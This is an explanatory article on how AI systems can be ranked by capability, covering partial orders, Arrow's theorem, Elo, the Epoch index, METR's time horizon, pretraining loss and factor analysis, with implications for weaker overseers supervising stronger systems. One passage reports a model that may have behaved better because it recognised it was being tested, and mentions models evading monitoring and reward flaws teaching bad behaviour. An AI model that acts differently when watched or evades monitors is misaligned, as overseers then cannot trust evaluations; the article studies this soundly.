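# Can AI systems be ranked from weaker to stronger, and what oversight arguments need from the ranking

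## What it means to call one AI system stronger than another

People who build, test and regulate AI systems routinely call one system stronger, or more capable, than another. Comparing AI systems is less simple than comparing people's heights, where one of any two people is always at least as tall as the other. A system that is better at writing code may be worse at proving theorems, translating or searching the web. Whether "stronger" has a clear meaning in such cases depends on the kind of ordering the speaker has in mind, and mathematics has more than one.

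The question matters for oversight, which means checking what an AI system does and correcting it. In many plans for overseeing advanced AI, the overseer, which may be a person or another model, supervises a system that the plans' proponents describe as stronger. Some of these plans use a series of overseers, each supervising a slightly stronger one, and so assume that the systems can be ranked in a single order. If they can't, an overseer might write worse code than the system it checks and still be better at finding flaws in that system's code. Another overseer might be better on average but very poor at the one task where a mistake would do harm. The phrase "weaker overseer" does not distinguish these situations, though they call for different safeguards.

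### Three systems, three benchmarks

Evaluators compare systems by means of benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed collection of test items with a rule for scoring the answers, and the result is usually a percentage. A battery is a set of benchmarks on which evaluators compare the same systems. Here is an invented battery of three, with invented scores:

| System | Coding | Mathematics | Translation |
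|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 90 |

One system *dominates* another if it does at least as well on every benchmark in the battery and better on at least one. A beats B on every benchmark, so A dominates B. C beats A on translation but loses to it on coding and mathematics, so neither dominates the other, which makes them *incomparable*. B and C are incomparable for the same reason.

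System X ranks at least as high as system Y exactly when s_i(X) ≥ s_i(Y) for every benchmark i, where s_i(X) is the score of X on benchmark i. This relation is a *partial order*. *Machine Learning and Data Analysis Using Posets* (Mwafise, 2024) gives the three conditions a partial order must meet: everything ranks at least as high as itself; if X ranks at least as high as Y, and Y as Z, then X ranks at least as high as Z; and if X and Y each rank at least as high as the other, they are the same thing. To meet the last condition, we treat two systems with identical scores on every benchmark as a single entry. A *total order* is a partial order in which any two members are comparable. The systems in the table do not form a total order, because some pairs are not comparable.

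A partial order can contain *chains*, which are sets in which every pair is comparable. Here A and B form a chain, but no chain contains C and either of the others. A *linear extension* is a full ranking that preserves every dominance relation. Three of the six possible rankings of these systems keep A above B: A, B, C; A, C, B; and C, A, B. C can come first, second or last without contradicting any score. As Mwafise notes, every partial order has a linear extension. Anyone can therefore turn any table of scores into a leaderboard, so a leaderboard is no evidence that the systems on it are comparable.

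The scores alone do not determine which linear extension to choose. The usual method is to average them. Equal weights give averages of 70 for A, 60 for C and 50 for B. If translation gets a share w of the weight, and coding and mathematics split the rest evenly, A's average is 75 − 15w, B's is 55 − 15w and C's is 45 + 45w. C comes last when w is below one sixth, second when w is between one sixth and one half, and first when w is above one half. B stays 20 points behind A whatever the weights, so only C's position depends on how the weights are set. Published single-number measures of capability can likewise rank two models in opposite orders.

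Combining the benchmarks by vote instead of by weighted average does not help much. B scores above C on two of the three benchmarks, so a majority vote gives the ranking A, B, C, whereas the equal-weight average gave A, C, B. Averaging each system's ranks across the benchmarks leaves B and C tied. Majority voting can also fail to produce a ranking. If three systems ranked A, B, C on coding, B, C, A on mathematics, and C, A, B on translation, then A would beat B, B would beat C, and C would beat A, on two of the three benchmarks each time.

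The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with at least three candidates and two voters, no rule for combining rankings can meet all five of these conditions: it accepts every possible combination of rankings, always returns a coherent overall ranking, places X above Y whenever every voter does, compares X and Y only by how the voters rank those two, and lets no single voter decide every outcome. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) applies the theorem to benchmarks, with metrics such as accuracy and speed as the voters and models as the candidates. It also explores ways around the result, because real metrics behave more systematically than the first condition allows for. For instance, majority voting gives a coherent ranking if the models can be arranged along a single line so that each metric's ranking peaks at one point and falls with distance from it on either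 side. Evaluators have to check whether a given battery of metrics has such a structure.

A comparison doesn't have to produce a single ranking. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers (2024)* compares algorithms that search for the best settings of a mathematical function. Its framework keeps the partial orders, which can leave some pairs unranked, and describes how they are distributed across test problems. It does so because methods that aim for a total order cannot represent incomparability.

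Dominance is limited because it is always relative to a particular battery of benchmarks. If A dominates B, adding a benchmark on which B beats A ends that dominance. Once each system has beaten the other on some benchmark, adding more benchmarks cannot make either one dominant. Long batteries therefore tend to contain fewer dominance relations than short ones, and the strength of a claim that one system dominates another "on everything" depends on which benchmarks were tested.

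Correlation is easy to confuse with dominance. The correlation between two benchmarks measures how far the systems that score high on one also score high on the other. It runs from +1, where the scores rise together in a straight line, through 0, where there is no linear relation, to −1. In the invented table, coding and mathematics correlate at exactly +1, while coding and translation correlate at about −0.43. Dominance compares two systems, whereas correlation describes a whole group, so two benchmarks can be highly correlated even when there are many pairs in which neither system dominates the other. If scores on two benchmarks follow a joint bell curve with a correlation of 0.9, about one pair of systems in seven is incomparable on those two benchmarks alone.

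### Incomparable, tied, and too close to tell apart

Incomparable systems are different from roughly equal ones, and philosophers who write about hard choices have a test that separates the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, neither of which seems better. If the two were exactly equal in value, a slightly improved legal career would have to beat the musical one, and it does not seem to. Similarly, if C's coding score in the table rises from 50 to 51, the new C dominates the old one but remains incomparable with A. If A and C had been tied, the extra point would have put C ahead.

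Some philosophers, including John Broome, dispute what the test is meant to prove. They hold that apparent cases of this kind come from vague words: one career may be better than the other or equal to it, but our language does not settle which. This objection does not apply to dominance on a fixed table, where the scores settle the comparison, but it has some force against the looser claim that A is "more capable overall" than C, since the ordinary meaning of "capable" does not fix how much translation should count. On either reading, an argument that needs A to be stronger than C lacks a firm basis. According to the encyclopedia, comparisons usually have three terms, the two things and the respect in which someone compares them, though speakers often leave the third unsaid. "Stronger" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the respect, such as coding or performance on a battery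 of tests.

A third situation is statistical, because a benchmark score is an estimate from a limited number of items, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. If a system answers 70 percent of 100 independent questions correctly, the margin of error is about nine points either way at the usual 95 percent confidence level, so another that scores 74 percent may be no better. NIST, the US standards institute, argues in its report AI 800-3 for explicit statistical models of benchmark results, which can estimate both the difficulty of the items and the uncertainty in the scores.

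Two systems that a test fails to tell apart are not necessarily tied. If X ties with Y and Y with Z, then X ties with Z, but approximate equality does not carry over in this way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* observes of physical measurement. For example, suppose three systems score 70, 77 and 84 percent on separate samples of 100 questions. Chance could easily explain the gap between the first and second, or between the second and third, but not the gap between the first and third. More questions will eventually separate systems that really differ, but if C is the better translator and A the better coder, no number of additional translation and coding questions will make them comparable.

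Noise can also make two systems look incomparable. If two systems have equal ability on ten benchmarks and chance alone decides each winner, one system or the other will win all ten only once in 512 trials on average. In the other 511, each system wins at least one benchmark, and someone reading the scores naively would call the pair incomparable. Concluding that two systems have different strengths therefore requires at least one win in each direction that is larger than chance would produce.

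### Better, and how much better

"A is better than B at coding" is an ordinal claim, which is only about order. "A is ahead of B by twice as much as B is ahead of C" is an interval claim, which requires equal steps on the scale to represent equal differences in the thing measured. The Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, is ordinal, so the gap between 3 and 4 need not equal the gap between 8 and 9. Celsius is an interval scale with an arbitrary zero, so 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30. Ratio scales such as Kelvin have a true zero, so they also support claims like "twice as hot".

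Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale of capability itself. If one pupil gets six answers out of ten on a mathematics test and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be absurd to call that pupil 50 percent better. Lewis separates any such inference into two steps, from the score to the trait the test measures, and from that trait to what people care about. Reasonably reliable steps are enough to support an ordinal claim, but an interval claim needs both steps to be almost exact. For example, a stopwatch measures a footballer's speed very well, and speed helps, but footballing ability does not rise in proportion to speed.

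Dominance depends only on the order of systems on each benchmark, so rescaling a benchmark without changing that order leaves every dominance relation intact. It can, however, change which system has the highest average. Suppose evaluators changed the benchmarks in the table so that a system earned credit only for getting five items right in a row, because real work consists of long tasks that one mistake can ruin. If the items are equally hard and successes are independent, each score is raised to the fifth power. A's scores of 80, 70 and 60 percent become roughly 33, 17 and 8, and C's scores of 50, 40 and 90 become 3, 1 and 59. The order on each benchmark is the same, and A still dominates B. But A used to lead C on average by 70 to 60, and now C leads A by 21 to 19. Averaging escapes Arrow's theorem by using the sizes of the gaps between scores as well as their order, so anyone who ranks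 systems by average has to show that those sizes are meaningful.

### What counts as one system

The table gives each system a single row, but evaluators test a model together with a prompt, a set of tools, a limit on computing before it answers, and often a *scaffold*, the surrounding program that feeds the model its task and carries out its actions. A scaffold may let the model alternate between reasoning and acting, make it write a full plan first, or give it separate planning, acting and reviewing roles. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tests the same models in all three designs because published scores mix the model's ability with the effects of its scaffold. When one team tests model A in its best scaffold and another team tests model B in theirs, the comparison is partly between scaffolds. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) argues more generally that a claim about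 a model's capability is really about a testing configuration if it omits how evaluators tested the model.

A ranking should therefore compare configurations, since a single model name covers many of them. To compare two models, an evaluator has to either keep the rest of the configuration the same or give each model the setup that suits it best and say so. These two methods measure different things and can rank the models differently.

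Which of two systems is stronger can also depend on how much computing they are allowed to use. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the UK AI Security Institute, compares a test with a tight computing budget to an examination of a human expert under severe time pressure. A failure may mean only that the model ran out of budget. The paper recommends reporting capability as a function of the computing allowed, and comparing generations of models over a wide range of matched budgets. Measured this way, two systems can be incomparable even on a single benchmark. If A solves more coding problems than C on a small budget and fewer on a large one, a claim that either is better at coding must specify the budget.

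Evaluators call the effort to get a model to show what it can do *elicitation*, and NAAIMES (2026), an evaluators' network, addresses it specifically in its guidance for outside testers. When elicitation is imperfect, reliable success on fresh problems still shows that a system can solve problems of that kind, but failure shows only that it did not solve them in this setup. A measured score is therefore closer to a lower bound on capability than to an estimate of it, and two lower bounds do not determine which system is more capable. With better tools, C's coding score might rise from 50 percent to 85, above A's 80, though better tools might raise A's score as well.

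Oversight requires a different measure for each system. For the overseer, the relevant measure is how well it performs in the configuration that does the checking, with the time and money available for it. For the supervised system, it is the most that system could do, because it may later run with better tools or a larger budget than its testers gave it. Ordinary benchmark scores measure neither, and comparing them overstates the overseer's relative strength whenever its test conditions were more generous than its working conditions.

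## Single-number measures of capability and where they disagree

Any measure that gives each system one number also gives a full ranking, even if the systems don't form a total order. Whether a higher rank means greater capability depends on what the measure assumes about the systems. The common measures are average benchmark scores, Elo ratings, the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and pretraining loss. They make different assumptions and can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

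### Average scores

Averaging benchmark scores lets a gain on one benchmark make up for a loss on another, at a rate that evaluators choose when they set the weights. Even with equal weights, benchmarks with more widely spread scores have more influence on the ranking. If every system scores between 88 and 92 percent on one benchmark and between 10 and 80 percent on another, the second will determine almost the whole ranking. The spread depends largely on how hard the benchmark is for current systems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that models of very different ability can all score 0 percent on a test that is too hard for them, or 100 percent on one that is too easy. A benchmark's influence on the average therefore grows and then fades as models improve, even if the weights stay the same.

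Averages also require a score for every system on every benchmark, but few systems have been tested on all of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses data on 179 models and 38 benchmarks but has only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

### Elo ratings and Bradley–Terry strengths

Elo ratings come from chess and need only a record of who beat whom. On some model leaderboards, a person sees two models' answers to the same request and picks the better one, which counts as a win. Underneath Elo lies the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a positive strength p and sets the chance that A beats B at p_A / (p_A + p_B). The odds of A beating B are then simply p_A to p_B. Elo puts these strengths on a logarithmic scale, so that

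P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400)),

where S_A and S_B are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points means a 64 percent chance of winning, whether the ratings are 300 and 200 or 3,000 and 2,900.

This formula assumes that odds multiply along a chain, which is a stronger assumption than that wins are transitive. If A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1, or about 86 percent of the time. Players in a rock-paper-scissors relation break this rule. If A beats B in 60 percent of games, B beats C in 60 percent and C beats A in 60 percent, the best-fitting strengths are all equal, so the ratings show a three-way tie even though one player in each pair usually wins.

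Where the formula fits, its numbers have a definite meaning, since doubling a player's strength doubles its odds against every opponent. But they measure how often a player wins, not how much better it is. In Lewis's example, two people apply for a job, and Alice is 10 percent more productive than Bob. An employer who can reliably detect differences of 1 percent will hire Alice nearly every time, so her rating will be far above Bob's. A less perceptive employer will choose almost at random, so the two ratings will be close, though neither applicant has changed. The same is true of a leaderboard based on human votes, where the gaps depend on how well voters can tell good answers from slightly better ones.

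### The Epoch Capabilities Index

In the simplest form of item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for examinations, a person of ability a answers a question of difficulty d correctly with probability 1 / (1 + e^(d − a)). Apart from the units, this is Elo's formula with the question as the opponent.

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a version with one more parameter and treats each whole benchmark as a single item. Ho and colleagues set out its equation:

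score(m,b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here score(m,b) is the expected score of model m on benchmark b. C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The slope α_b sets how quickly scores on the benchmark rise with capability. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50 percent. If the slope is 1, the expected score is 88 percent for a model two units above the difficulty and 27 percent for a model one unit below it.

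Capabilities, difficulties and slopes can't be observed directly, so Ho and colleagues estimate them together. They start with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then use least squares to bring the expected scores as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values. The data don't determine the scale, because the expected scores stay the same if every capability and difficulty is raised by the same amount, or if they are all doubled and the slopes halved. The paper therefore gives one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

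The method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, provided that other models link their results. The price is an assumption about every pair of models. Take models X and Y with C_X > C_Y, and any benchmark b with a positive slope. Subtracting D_b from both sides gives C_X − D_b > C_Y − D_b. Multiplying by a positive α_b preserves the inequality, and σ always rises, so

σ(α_b(C_X − D_b)) > σ(α_b(C_Y − D_b)).

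One-dimensional IRT with positive slopes assumes that, of any two models with different capability values, the one with the higher value dominates the other, meaning it has the higher expected score on every benchmark that fits the equation, including future ones. The fitted ranking is therefore not evidence of dominance, because no set of benchmark results could lead to the conclusion that two models are incomparable.

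On the invented coding, mathematics and translation benchmarks, system C beat system A on translation and lost on the other two. Whichever system gets the higher capability value, the equation will predict the wrong order on at least one benchmark. The conflict then shows up only in the residuals, the differences between predicted and actual scores.

Real residuals contain such conflicts. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation accounts on average for 81 percent of the variation, a good fit for such a simple formula. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the equation predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the two developers optimise for different things.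 They concede that it is "of course not the case" that a single number captures capability cleanly, but they use one for simplicity. Factor analysis of the scores could estimate how much a second number would add.

Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low overall score despite being very capable in its own field. It also publishes separate indices for particular domains, so a model might score 160 on mathematics but 155 overall. Epoch AI refits the whole index as results come in, so a model's score can change even when only other models' data have changed.

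The order of some neighbouring models on the index is also uncertain. In Epoch AI's published figures, o1 scores 142.67, Gemini 2.5 Pro 144.63 and o3 147.06. The 90 percent interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro (142.62 to 147.29) overlaps the intervals of both OpenAI models.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expresses capability as a length of time. Its researchers measure how long skilled people take to complete each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They run a model on the same tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures:

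P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

In this equation, t is the time a person needs for the task, and α sets how sharply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which its chance of success is 50 percent, and models with longer horizons rank higher.

This equation is nearly the same as the index's, but it uses human working time in place of estimated difficulty. The approach assumes that human time orders tasks by difficulty for models as well, so a one-hour debugging task and a one-hour cybersecurity task count as equally hard for every model. A model that is good at debugging and poor at cybersecurity gets a single horizon, between those it would get on each kind of task alone.

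The ranking can also depend on the choice of 50 percent. Suppose model A has a horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.7, and model B has a horizon of 100 minutes and a slope of 1.4, using natural logarithms. A leads at 50 percent, but solving the equation for t at 80 percent success gives about 17 minutes for A and 37 for B. B therefore does better on short tasks, which it usually completes, even though A does better on long tasks, which it often fails. For an overseer who must not miss an error, the 80 percent figure would matter more than the 50 percent figure, and a 99 percent figure perhaps even more. Lewis observes that the slopes of real models appear so similar that fitting a separate one for each may add too little to justify the effort, so crossings of this size may be uncommon.

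METR also reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as models improve (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

### Pretraining loss

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Later stages, mainly reinforcement learning, use rewards to train the base model to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant.

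Loss measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token in the text, evaluators take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The average is the loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 in natural logarithms and a perplexity (e raised to the loss) of 2, as if it were choosing each time between two equally likely tokens. Lower loss is better, and any two base models can be ranked if they are tested on the same text and scored in the same units.

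The ranking orders systems by how well they predict the chosen text. Treating it as a ranking of capability means assuming that better prediction goes with better performance at everything else, and that later training doesn't change the order.

### The order and the gaps

These measures broadly agree on many models. Ho and colleagues found that their capability values account for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. Lewis, who is sceptical of all such scales, accepts that they put models in roughly the right order but objects to the gaps they show between models.

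The logistic curve determines the size of the gaps in the index. With a slope of 1, going from 50 to 73 percent on a benchmark is a gain of one unit, and so is going from 73 to 88 or from 88 to 95. If the curve were a straight line, those gains would be 23, 15 and 7 points, and the progress of a model that made all three would seem to be slowing. The two curves fit the data almost equally well. In a comparison Lewis cites, the logistic curve accounted for 86.4 percent of the variation in scores and a straight line with cut-off ends for 86.8 percent.

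Lewis also replaced each model's index value with its rank, so that the best model is one place above the next. The values and ranks correlate at about 0.97, so plots of progress look much the same with all the information about distance removed. Lewis doesn't treat this as a refutation, because any reasonably even spread of scores would correlate closely with its own ranks. But it does mean that a smooth-looking index plot is little evidence that the index has measured distances correctly.

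The index also rests on a stronger assumption, that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, which can only be shifted or stretched. Lewis argues that without this assumption, any rescaling of capability that preserves the order of the systems would fit the data equally well. Epoch AI holds that the scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but it adds that other things people care about need not be linear in the index.

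Claude Opus 4.6 ranks above Opus 4.5 on METR's time horizon, but the size of the gap depends on how minutes translate into capability. Lewis gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719. If capability is proportional to minutes, the 426-minute step was larger than all progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. If capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of minutes, the step was about 1.3 doublings, continuing a long series of doublings. In Ho and colleagues' conversion between their capability scale and the time horizon, the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability, so steady progress on their scale is exponential progress on METR's.

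Even the order depends somewhat on which benchmarks are included. If evaluators add several hard coding benchmarks to an index, a model especially strong at coding will rise, partly because what the index counts as "general" capability now includes more coding. Lewis suspects that something like this happened in 2024, when reasoning models arrived together with a wave of new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Benchmarks released from 2024 onward have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones. The newer tests may exaggerate differences between the newer models, or, as Lewis concedes, they may distinguish better between models and the index may have allowed for this correctly.

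For oversight, the size of the gaps between systems matters as much as their order. A plan in which each overseer supervises a "slightly" stronger system needs a scale on which "slightly" has a consistent meaning, and a roughly correct ranking does not provide such a scale.

### Loss or capability as the basis for a limit

The choice between measures became a practical dispute in late 2026. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues for using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Under these standards, labs would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a given milestone.

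The case for loss is that one number covers a wide range of abilities and doesn't hit a ceiling as quickly as benchmarks do. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which might give warning of abilities that nobody has yet built a test for. Pachocki argues that most methods of building AI harness intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. 杨 (2026), in the Chinese news summary *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, lists the levels at which Pachocki saw new abilities appear: fluent conversation at a loss of about 0.99, efficient step-by-step reasoning at about 0.91, transformative ability in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics below 0.8, and solutions to long-open mathematical problems at about 0.76. These levels were matched to abilities in retrospect, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes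 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own losses. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it. Kaplan's first objection is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. The figures below list OpenAI's published losses alongside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. They come from a Chinese report on Kaplan's post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

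| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's internal index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four models but comes third on the index. A limit that became stricter as loss improved would stop GPT-4.5 before o1 and before o3, which scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the index. A second Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives the same index scores and reaches the same conclusion about GPT-4.5 and o3. The two measures also differ for Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 all have a loss of 0.279, while their index scores rise from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

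Anthropic computed the index scores itself, so the reversal needs an independent check. The reference entry *Epoch AI* says that Anthropic's version draws on hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal, and isn't directly comparable with the public index. But a year before the dispute, Ho and colleagues had already put GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and o3 at 2.51 on their original scale. Those scores convert to about 137 and 147 on a scale where the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150. The index therefore ranks o3 above GPT-4.5 even without Anthropic's private tests.

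The reversal proves less than it seems to, because loss describes the base model and the index describes the finished system. Someone who thinks later training mainly draws out what pretraining put in could accept every figure in the table and still want to limit loss, in order to limit what later training can draw out. According to 杨, Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning can greatly improve a model's performance without lowering its perplexity. The disagreement is over how much that matters. From GPT-4o to o3, later training accompanied a gain of 22 index points while loss hardly changed. A person who has to supervise o3 learns little from the fact that GPT-4.5's base model predicts text better.

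Kaplan's other objections concern how labs would respond to such a limit. 机器之心 reports that a developer could make its loss look worse by changing how training winds down or by adding other training objectives, without weakening the finished model. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would cost the developer almost nothing. But a developer could lower an index score only by selling a worse product or misreporting its results.

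A limit that covers only pretraining might also push labs towards smaller base models with more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier because flaws in the reward can teach bad behaviour. Kaplan cites automated audits of four Claude models that went through later training together, in which misbehaviour scores fell as the base models grew, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, in part because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. However, OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan answers that the models used as monitors will improve too.

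Loss also can't yet be used to rank models across companies. Each lab measures it on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, as *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports from Kaplan's post. Claude 1, from March 2023, has a published loss of 0.313, and GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, has one of 0.761. Ranking the models by these numbers would put Claude 1 well ahead, although it is far weaker.

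The measures also disagree about how fast models are improving. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar loss, though they are almost three years apart and OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. But 机器之心 reports that METR found no matching acceleration in the Epoch index.

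Kaplan instead proposes keeping loss as an early warning while also tracking the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A rule that stopped development when any one of these crossed its own threshold would not need to combine them, so it would not need a total order.

### Combining measures that disagree

Models could be ranked on each measure and the results merged into a single ranking, but Arrow's theorem limits how well such rankings can be merged. In 2024, Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt applied the theorem to benchmarks made of many tasks, treating the tasks as voters. They found a trade-off between diversity and stability: the more the tasks' rankings of the models differ, the more easily irrelevant changes can alter the overall ranking.

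Gordienko and colleagues found failures of this kind in published results for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice tests in 57 subjects. They ranked models by accuracy, speed and brevity of output. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two, so a majority vote gave no ranking. They found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects when they searched over sets of three accuracy and efficiency measures.

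Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles, but adding a third model can then reverse the order of two others. On high-school world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked third of 15 models and GPT-3.5 fifth. Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, was then added to the ranking. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude 3 Opus dropped one place on speed and GPT-3.5 did not. This put GPT-3.5 fourth overall and Claude 3 Opus fifth, although neither model's scores had changed. Similar reversals occurred in 44 subjects.

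A weighted average of the scores has neither problem, but its result depends on the chosen weights, so none of these methods is neutral. Some real data avoid the conflict. Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of models and measures for the single-peaked pattern that lets majority voting produce a coherent ranking. The pattern held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of them, or about 41 percent.

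## The general factor in benchmark results

Ho and colleagues gave each model a single capability number but acknowledged that one number could not fully capture capability. Principal component analysis and factor analysis estimate how much such a number leaves out. Psychologists have long used both methods on human mental tests. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one test tended to do well on the rest, and he proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence or *g*, explained the pattern. Since 2023 researchers have applied the same methods to AI, treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. Almost every study finds one large dimension in the scores. The size of that dimension and the number of smaller ones vary between studies, and much of this variation comes from differences in method.

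### From a table of correlations to a factor

Suppose evaluators test many models on coding, mathematics, translation and summarising, and the scores correlate like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Coding | Mathematics | Translation | Summarising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mathematics | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Translation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Summarising | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |

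Every correlation is positive, a pattern that psychologists call a *positive manifold*. Coding and mathematics correlate more strongly with each other than either does with the two language tasks.

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the weighted sum of scores that spreads the models out most, with the squared weights adding up to 1. Analysts usually first rescale each benchmark to a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean), so the four benchmarks have a total variance of 4. For this table, PCA gives every benchmark a weight of 0.5. The resulting sum, called the first component, has a variance of 2.8, which is 70 percent of the total.

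The second component must be uncorrelated with the first. It has weights of 0.5 on coding and mathematics and −0.5 on translation and summarising, so it separates models that are relatively good at technical work from models that are relatively good at language. Its variance is 0.8, or 20 percent of the total. The other two components account for 5 percent each. These four variances are the *eigenvalues* of the table. A benchmark's *loading* on a component is its correlation with that component. Here every benchmark has a loading of 0.84 on the first component and either 0.45 or −0.45 on the second.

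PCA only redescribes the scores, whereas *factor analysis* proposes how they came about. In its simplest form,

x_i = λ_i f + e_i

where x_i is a model's score on benchmark i, f is the model's value on a hidden factor, λ_i is the benchmark's loading on that factor, and e_i is whatever is peculiar to the benchmark, including chance error. If one factor lay behind all the scores, the correlation between any two benchmarks would equal the product of their loadings. No set of loadings does this for the invented table. The closest fit by least squares gives every benchmark a loading of about 0.77, which predicts a correlation of 0.6 for every pair. That is too low for coding with mathematics and too high for coding with translation. Two factors reproduce the table exactly, if each benchmark loads at 0.89 on the factor for its own group and the two factors correlate at 0.625.

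A published "share of variance" depends on how analysts calculate it. In this one table, the first principal component accounts for 70 percent of the variance. The single factor accounts for 60 percent, because factor analysis excludes variance specific to each benchmark. If analysts extract two factors and make the first as large as possible, that first factor accounts for 65 percent of all the variance, or 81 percent of the variance that the benchmarks share.

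Analysts can also *rotate* the factors, redrawing the axes so that each benchmark loads mainly on one of them. Before rotation, the table shows a strong general factor and a weaker contrast between technical and language tasks. After rotation, it shows two correlated abilities of equal size. The two descriptions fit the data equally well, so a study that reports several abilities doesn't necessarily contradict one that reports a general factor.

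### How many factors to keep

Any real table yields as many components as it has benchmarks, and most of those components reflect noise. Kaiser's rule, the oldest rule of thumb, keeps a component if its eigenvalue is above 1, which means the component carries more variance than a single benchmark. In small samples the rule keeps too many components, because chance alone produces some correlations.

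*Parallel analysis*, which the psychologist John Horn introduced in 1965, checks whether a factor's eigenvalue is larger than chance would produce. Analysts generate thousands of random tables of the same size, or shuffle each benchmark's scores among the models, and compute the eigenvalues each time. They keep a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the corresponding one in 95 percent of the random tables. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies this test to 19 models on five benchmarks, using shuffled scores. The largest eigenvalue is 4.50, against a threshold of 2.06, and the second is 0.35, against a threshold of 1.48, so analysts would keep the first factor and drop the second.

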